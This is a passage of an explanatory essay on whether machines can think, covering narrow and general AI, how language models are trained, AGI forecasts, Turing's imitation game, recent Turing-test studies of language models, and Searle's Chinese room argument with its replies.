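# Whether Machines Can Think: Narrow Machine Learning, General Artificial Intelligence and Forecasts of Its Arrival

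## What thinking, narrow AI and general AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. The question of whether such a machine could think is older than the computer, and René Descartes answered no in 1637. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question with the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation.

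Today, the question of whether machines can think concerns breadth of ability. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could do little besides play chess. Researchers call such systems narrow AI because they are competent at one task or a small family of tasks. They contrast narrow AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human breadth and depth of ability across cognitive tasks. Some researchers think today's systems already qualify as AGI, others expect it within a few years, and others think it is decades away. Some philosophers deny that running a program could ever amount to thinking, however much the program can do.

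### Four senses of "thinking"

People who disagree about whether machines can think often mean different things by "think". In the simplest sense, a machine thinks if it does what we would call intelligent in a person. Turing's test measures only this kind of behaviour.

Understanding is the grasp of what words and symbols mean. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished it from behaviour using a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story never says whether he ate it, but Schank's program could answer questions of this kind because it held a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle accepted that the program could answer them but argued, using a thought experiment called the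 Chinese room, that it understood the story no more than an adding machine would.

Reasoning, as an inner process, is working out an answer. A correct answer does not show whether a system inferred it or looked it up in a table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates reasoning with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once proposed a sugar cube, then defended it clue by clue. A model that wrote out intermediate steps tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Researchers still dispute how faithfully these steps reflect the computation that produces the answer.

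The fourth sense of thinking is conscious experience, which means there is something it feels like to be the machine. Whether a machine has experiences is a separate question from what it can do, such as prove theorems. The arguments and forecasts below concern behaviour, understanding and reasoning. The forecasts are almost entirely about behaviour, since they predict what machines will be able to do, while the philosophical objections are mostly about understanding and reasoning.

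AI researchers draw a similar line when they define their field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, sort definitions of AI by whether the goal is a system that thinks or one that acts, and by whether the standard is human performance or ideal rationality. A chess program that searches millions of positions and plays the best move acts rationally, but nobody supposes that it thinks like a human player.

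### How a learning system works

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers build a system by adjusting its parameters to fit data or rewards instead of writing its rules by hand. For a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, for example, the data are many thousands of images, each labeled by a radiologist. The parameters are the weights of a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The training objective is a formula, usually called the loss, that measures how far the network's output is from the label.

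Training repeats one cycle. The network receives an image and gives, say, a 30% probability of pneumonia where the radiologist found pneumonia, so the loss is high. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. After many cycles, the early layers of an image network typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. The engineers then test the network on images that were not used in training. Good performance on cases that differ from the training cases is called generalisation, and much of the argument over AGI is about how broadly machines can generalise.

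The X-ray network is narrow because it can only turn an image into a probability and cannot be used for any other task. Game-playing systems are also narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four out of five games of the board game Go in 2016, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it could not have read the rules of Go in plain English and written a program to play. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won at chess in 1997, was just as narrow, even though it relied largely on rules that its engineers wrote rather than learning.

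A large language model (LLM) has the same ingredients but a different objective. It is trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

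Training a model to predict the next token produces breadth because text covers so many subjects. To predict well in a translation, a chemistry answer, a computer program or the record of a chess game, the weights must capture some of the regularities of translation, chemistry, programming and chess. Because text is both input and output, a user can choose from thousands of tasks after training by describing the one they want, whereas engineers fix the X-ray network's task before training. One of the main disputes is whether a model handles so many tasks because it generalises widely or because its training text already held examples of nearly all of them.

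Training on prediction alone produces a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, developers then train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others according to human preference or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to write a long "chain of thought" before they answer. Developers can also turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and letting it take a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, which controls what information it receives and stores and what actions it can take, is called its scaffolding, or in a test its harness. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands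 of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

By late 2026 the strongest of these agents can work for days on loosely specified engineering problems and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says of the model of that name. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of freelance projects.

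### Strong and weak, general and narrow

"Strong AI" and "general AI" concern different questions, though some writers use them as synonyms. Searle introduced strong and weak AI as two claims about what a computer program is. The weak claim, which he did not dispute, is that the computer is a powerful tool for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind. The strong claim is that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" that literally understands, and that its program explains how human understanding works.

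Later writers distinguish weak from strong AI slightly differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines weak AI as the view that machines act, or may come to act, intelligently, and strong AI as the further view that these actions can be real intelligence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong AI requires all human mental powers, including conscious experience. Each version concerns what underlies a machine's performance, whereas "general" and "narrow" describe the range of tasks it can perform.

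Whether a machine thinks is a separate question from how general its abilities are. Schank's program was extremely narrow and did little besides answer questions about simple stories, yet enthusiasts claimed that it understood them, and Searle set out to refute that claim. A system that outdid human professionals at every kind of desk work would count as AGI on most definitions, but Searle's argument, if sound, would still fully apply to it. AGI could therefore arrive just as soon if Searle is right, and its arrival would not prove him wrong.

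Descartes thought that a machine might do some things as well as any person or better, but would always fail at others, and that these failures would show it did not act from knowledge. He called reason "a universal instrument" and said that a mechanism needs a special arrangement for each action. He thus treated generality as evidence of thought, as many people still do when a system can do more kinds of things than they expected. Anyone who treats thought and generality as separate concepts has to argue for this inference.

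A third term, "general-purpose AI", requires much less of a system than "AGI" does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to any system that can perform a variety of tasks. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules and cannot hold a conversation, but the report includes it because researchers can adapt such models to several problems in biochemistry.

### Where the term AGI came from

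The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud defined the term wholly by behaviour and usefulness. He meant systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that they did not have to be "conscious" or have any other capacity their work did not require.

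The phrase did not catch on until others came up with it again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for much the same idea and "narrow AI" for its opposite, which is one reason people confuse the strong/weak distinction with the general/narrow one. Goertzel rejected "strong AI" because Searle had already given it another meaning, and because its natural opposite, "weak", seemed unfair as a description of systems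 like Deep Blue, which played chess very well.

Goertzel also liked the echo of the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to measure, though the echo is somewhat misleading. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer ran the same analysis on language models and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks. That figure is high partly because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. It also doesn't measure how capable the models are, because scores can rise and fall together while all of them stay far below a human expert's. AI researchers who speak of general intelligence,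 by contrast, usually mean a wide range of abilities at a high standard.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson said the term arbitrarily split her field into people supposedly doing meaningful work and people with "narrow" aims, though some of the narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. A more practical complaint is that the term has no agreed threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another. Some people add qualifiers when they use the term. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

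### How to read a forecast of a date

A careful forecaster spreads the probability of AGI's arrival over many years rather than naming a single one. Forecasters usually write this as a running total, giving the probability that AGI will have arrived by the end of 2030, by the end of 2040, and so on. The year in which the total reaches 50% is the forecaster's median.

Aguilera Briones cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Reporting only the 2047 date leaves out both the 10% chance of arrival by 2027 and the 50% chance of a wait beyond 2047. If 2027 ends without such machines, that would not prove the forecast wrong, because it gave that outcome a 90% chance. The wording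 of the question matters as much as the spread of dates. The researchers' median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although machines that can do every task would seem able to do every job.

"Median" can also refer to a group. If three forecasters have personal medians of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the group's median is the middle answer, 2040, while the average is about 2057. Survey researchers tend to prefer the median because one very late date can make the average much later. Also, a forecaster who thinks the event may never happen has no average arrival date.

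Because AGI may never arrive, a forecast needs a second number, the probability *p* that it ever does. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that AGI arrives by year *t*, given that it arrives at all. The plain probability of arrival by year *t* is then *p* × *G*(*t*). If a forecaster puts *p* at 80% and has a conditional median of 2050, the plain probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The plain median falls later, in the year when *G* reaches 62.5%. If *p* is below 50%, the plain probability never reaches 50%, so there is no plain median. A sceptic who gives AGI a one-in-three chance of ever being built can still consistently report a conditional median of 2050.

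## Turing's case for judging thought by behaviour

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those came from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed asking instead how well a machine could do in a game of impersonation, which an experiment could settle.

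### The imitation game

Turing first described the game with three people: a man, a woman and an interrogator in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The players type their messages so that the interrogator can't judge by their voices. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he might describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be telling it too.

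A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man and a woman play, so the man's success rate is the standard for the machine. Turing did not make clear whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a human being. In most modern versions, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

The typed messages keep physical abilities out of the contest while letting the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent declines to write the sonnet and solves the chess problem. After about 30 seconds, it gives the sum as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because its accuracy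 would otherwise give it away.

Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail the game for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one" but said it need not worry anyone if a machine could be built to play well. He therefore treated success in the game as good enough grounds for saying that a machine thinks, but not as a requirement.

### Why a digital computer is the right machine

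Turing allowed only digital computers to play, and he argued that this was less of a restriction than it seemed. His argument concerns "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. One of his examples is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it. A lamp lights up in one of the wheel's three positions. A small table describes this machine completely, giving the wheel's next position for each position of the wheel and lever, and whether the lamp is on for each position of the wheel.

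Anyone who has the table can predict what the wheel will do, and so can a computer that stores the table. With enough speed and storage, a computer can predict any other discrete-state machine in the same way, which is why Turing called digital computers "universal". An engineer who wants a different machine only has to write a different program. The question therefore becomes whether one computer, with enough speed and storage and the right program, could play the game well.

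Universality also gave Turing a reason to think that a machine's material does not matter. Charles Babbage designed his Analytical Engine in the nineteenth century to be entirely mechanical, yet in principle it could compute whatever an electronic computer can. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers has no theoretical importance. He acknowledged that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, so universality does not prove that a computer can do what a brain does. He relied on the weaker claim that a computer could imitate the nervous system closely enough that an interrogator reading typed answers could not take advantage of the difference.

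### The nine objections

Turing replied to nine objections, some much more serious than others. The theological objection is that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God gives only to humans. Turing answered that an omnipotent God could give a soul to a machine. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. The mathematical objection draws on Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems have limits, and the argument from informality draws on the lack of any complete set of rules for human conduct. Turing responded to the argument from continuity in the nervous system by pointing to the typed answers.

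Another objection is that there are things no machine will ever do, such as fall in love, learn from experience or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought people inferred these limits from the machines they had seen, most of which were built for one narrow purpose and had very little storage. Turing also considered an objection based on extrasensory perception. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, which later research has not supported, and he suggested putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

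The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the argument from consciousness in a 1949 lecture. He said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and knew that it had written it. A machine that merely signalled feelings would be "an easy contrivance". Turing replied that, taken strictly, this meant the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same standard, nobody could be sure that anyone else thinks. People avoid this conclusion with what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

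He then compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The author replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the author objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the author says the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine an easy contrivance if it could keep answering like this.

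This is a good reply to someone who demands direct access to a machine's feelings before granting that it has any. It is less effective against someone who believes other people are conscious partly because they have the same kind of brain, since that person has a reason to treat machines differently without doubting other minds. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question about the game.

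Lady Lovelace's objection comes from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that she was judging from the evidence available to her. The Engine was a universal machine, so if any discrete-state machine can originate something, the Engine could have done so, given enough storage and speed.

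A variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what would follow from his own instructions. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tended to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A critic can respond that surprise only shows the user's ignorance, since a roll of a die can be surprising too. Turing's better answer was that a machine could learn, and that its teacher would then often not know what was going on inside it. Later evidence favours him. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and its engineers could not have put the solutions into it because nobody knew them.

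### The forecast and the child machine

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The claim that machines think is still disputed, although some researchers argued in 2026 that the machines he envisaged have arrived.

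The 70% figure is often mistaken for the pass mark. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the organisers of a 2014 contest at the University of Reading made this mistake when they announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

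Turing thought the main difficulty would be writing the program. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away. He suggested a faster method, writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would build a simple child machine, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can look for a change that fixes it.

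The education would include rewards, which would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which would make it less likely. Turing saw that this would be very slow on its own, because each reward or punishment conveys so little information, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine instructions in a language as well. Training shapes the behaviour of current language models, as it would have shaped the child machine's, and in both cases rewards are only part of the training. But most of the models' knowledge comes from predicting text, which Turing did not propose.

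### Functionalism

Turing described a test for thinking but did not offer a theory of what a mind is. The theory closest to his test was behaviourism, which holds that a mental state is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. The philosopher Ned Block reviewed the standard arguments against behaviourism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). One is that we cannot say what a person with a given desire will do without mentioning their other mental states. Someone who wants an ice cream, for example, will take the cone they are offered only if they realise what it is and have no stronger reason to refuse. Another argument, from Hilary Putnam, is that a perfect actor could be in pain without ever showing it, or act as if in pain without ever feeling any.

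Functionalism deals with the first problem by including the other mental states in the definition. On this view, a state is pain because of what it does. Injury typically causes it, and it causes distress, a wish for it to stop and, if nothing prevents this, crying out. Putnam's early version from 1967, which Block describes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, used the same kind of table that Turing used for his wheel. The table defines each state by the output and the next state that follow each input. A set of electrical switches with the same table as the wheel would have the same three states. Similarly, a computer could have beliefs and pains if its internal states were related to each other, and to its inputs and outputs, as a person's are.

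Functionalism supports Turing's view that a mind could be made of any material. It does not fully support his test, because two systems can give the same answers while their internal states are organised differently. A functionalist can treat good conversation as strong evidence of thought, but has to allow that a machine could converse well without any internal state that works like a belief.

### Block's look-up machine

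Block described such a machine. He began with every sequence of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of sequences is enormous but finite, because a language has finitely many words and a person can type only so many in an hour. Programmers keep each sequence that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies consistent, they might base them all on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. They then record these conversations on tape.

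When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. The interrogator replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. This continues for an hour. If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator could say. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

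Block denied that this argument would make every computer's intelligence that of its programmers. He argued that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its solutions are its own, just as a child's are, even if the parents contributed greatly to the child's abilities.

The most common reply is that the machine is far too big to exist. By Block's own rough estimate, if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation has 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no machine that merely memorises its answers can pass the Turing test.

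Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to converse sensibly, one imaginary machine that has this capacity without being intelligent is enough to refute the definition. Defenders of the test could also require the machine to converse without an astronomical search, but Block pointed out that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, which is what he said mattered. Hanoch Ben-Yami defends behaviourism differently in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it is unintelligent.

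Block's argument refutes the definition of thinking as doing well in the test, but it weakens the test much less as a source of evidence. Turing asked whether "imaginable" computers could do well, so an imaginary machine is a fair counterexample to the definition. No real interrogator, however, will ever meet a machine that stores every conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. They could store at most a vanishingly small fraction of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, so the model has to compute its replies in some other way. Block did warn that a real machine might need far less storage than his, because people are often bored or inattentive in conversation, and a limited set of stored replies plus some tricks might do as well as most people.

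### Turing tests on language models

The best-known program that relies on tricks is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. It imitates a psychotherapist by looking for key words, so someone who mentions their father might get a stock question about fathers. Researchers now use it as a baseline in Turing tests, because interrogators who can't tell ELIZA from a person are probably not paying attention.

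The first tests of language models mostly used a simpler, two-party game, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that after five minutes, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a much larger game with two-minute chats, in which more than 1.5 million players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time, but only 60% when it was a bot. Turing's three-party game should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

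Jones and Bergen ran this harder version and first released the results in 2025 (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as the human player. Each interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and up to five minutes to decide which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games.

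They gave the models one of two prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some background, such as recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%.

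| System and prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | Online participants, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online participants, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
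| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the actual humans were. ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators were not just guessing. The 15-minute games were a replication with 205 new participants, which used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Even with the extra time, interrogators could not pick out the person.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They set no time limit, and all but one of their participants identified the machine. Unlike Jones and Bergen, they also had men and women play Turing's original game, to score the machine by his criterion. The conflict is more likely due to the model and the prompt than to this difference in scoring. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and its prompt told it to write in formal language. GPT-4o without a persona also did badly in Jones and Bergen's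 experiment. Scoring by Turing's criterion would probably not have changed Jones and Bergen's result, because a machine that wins 73% of its games would meet it unless men fooled the interrogator even more often.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, later tested whether models could pass without a time limit and without a persona written by researchers. They ran the three-party game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, using a prompt that a model had written, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected the judges to do better than chance, partly because models have seen much less Finnish than English. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the judges were far less accurate than those who detected GPT-4-Turbo almost perfectly. The software also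 gave the model the length of the human's answer, which may have helped it.

Models do not pass for human in every setting. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions in which each participant was both judge and respondent, and the models only sometimes passed. Segersven also took part in an earlier study in which a model that could use rock climbers' slang could not talk convincingly about fear while climbing.

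### What passing shows

These results show that people often can't tell a suitably prompted model from a person in a typed conversation, and that Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late if one ignores his estimate of storage. LLaMa-3.1-405B needs about 6,500 times as much storage as he predicted. His 30% was a low threshold, however, since even ELIZA, which nobody thinks understands anything, won 27% of its games against online participants.

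The results' implications for intelligence are less clear, because most interrogators did not test for it. Jones and Bergen found that 61% of games included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. When interrogators explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo. Some correctly picked the human because that player didn't know something an AI would have known. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

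Even as a measure of humanlikeness, the test depends on what judges believe about machines. Segersven and Henttonen found 23 exchanges in which judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. The judges were right in only 2 and wrong in 15, mostly because the model had written the colloquial answer. Judges who learn that models can write slang will stop relying on it, and the same model may then do worse. GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it only had to fit the interrogators' idea of a human better than the other player did.

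The effect of the prompt is the clearest sign that the test measures something other than intelligence. With the same weights, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with the basic prompt and 73% with the persona prompt. Instructions to be shy and use slang did not make the model better at reasoning, so better reasoning cannot explain why it passed with one prompt and failed with the other. Jones and Bergen argue that the pass still counts, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can imitate a person, but it does not show that the test measures intelligence.

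## The case that computation does not produce understanding

Block's argument applied only to machines that look up their replies. Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, because a person could follow the same program by hand and still not understand the conversation.

### The Chinese room

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions and the rules a program, or that he is handing back answers.

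In time his Chinese answers become as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also ask him questions about English stories, and he answers those equally well because he speaks English. Nobody reading the two sets of answers could tell that he understands only the English ones. A computer running the Chinese program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either. He meant that its understanding is zero, rather than partial like his own understanding of German.

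Others had already imagined people doing a computer's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a chess program that Turing wrote for a human operator, who did not need to know how to play. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to each other. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

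### The argument in steps

Searle later turned the thought experiment into a general argument about syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for manipulating them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) argued as follows:

1. Computer programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantics, because thoughts are about things.
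3. Syntax alone is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The Chinese room supports premise 3, since the man has all the syntax he could need and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle then added the premise that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's, and that no machine could get those powers just by running a program.

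Searle considered the brain a thinking machine and said that people might one day build another out of silicon. He argued that such a machine would think because of what its material does, as a stomach digests because of its chemistry. A computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of thought to think.

Searle's comparison helps his argument only if thinking is more like digestion than like arithmetic. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator still produces the right sums. Searle would reply that neither machine knows that "4" means four, but a critic can fairly say that this assumes the conclusion.

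Other critics attack premise 1. A running computer, unlike a program on a shelf, is a physical system whose states cause one another. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle answered that defenders of strong AI can't appeal to the machine's physical details, because strong AI treats them as irrelevant. But a program fixes which of the machine's states cause which others, and that pattern of causes is real even though many materials could have it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks such a pattern is what could give something a mind. If premise 3 is only a truth about abstract symbols, it can't settle whether he is right.

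### Four replies

Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, his notes and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. They reject premise 3 and deny that the thought experiment supports it, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger". Several philosophers have replied that one head might contain two minds. David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, imagines people asking in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what they had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories and beliefs. Any understanding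 the program creates would therefore belong to someone else, and Searle's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence against it.

Searle objected that the only reason to believe in this second mind is that the system passes the Turing test, and the adequacy of that test is part of the dispute. He added that a stomach can also be described as processing information, so it too would have to understand. The stomach is a poor comparison, because defenders of the reply attribute understanding only to systems with the right organisation, and nobody has shown that a stomach has it. But Searle was right that the reply only blocks his proof that the system doesn't understand, and gives no positive reason to think it does.

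The robot reply is to put the computer in a robot that sees through a camera, walks about and hammers nails. People who give this reply can accept all of Searle's premises, but they deny that his conclusion covers a program with the right connections to the world. Searle pointed out that they have already given up the claim that the program is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and learns no Chinese. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in response that a man shuffling symbols in a robot's head is the wrong kind of connection, and that one bad connection does not show that every connection would fail. Fodor conceded that nobody knew what the right kind was.

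The brain-simulator reply concerns a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Supporters of the reply say that if she understands the story, so does the program. Because the simulation is only a program, they are denying premise 3. Searle responded by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a large set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The correct answers come out at the end, but Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thought the simulation copied the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

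The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought Searle was right about programs that follow explicit rules but wrong about neural networks. Searle replied with a "Chinese gym", in which many English speakers each do the work of one part of a network and none of them learns any Chinese. He added that one person could do all their calculations, one after another. Given enough time, a person could also do a language model's calculations by hand.

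The Churchlands doubted that intuitions about such a case are reliable. They compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. Searle answered that light has a physical explanation, whereas symbols have no physical powers of their own.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn posed a harder case for Searle. He imagined surgeons replacing a patient's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The patient would keep talking as before. If the chips lack the causal powers that Searle thought meaning requires, the patient would at some point stop meaning anything by the words, and nobody, including the patient, could report the change. Searle's position allows this result, but it is a serious drawback of the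 theory.

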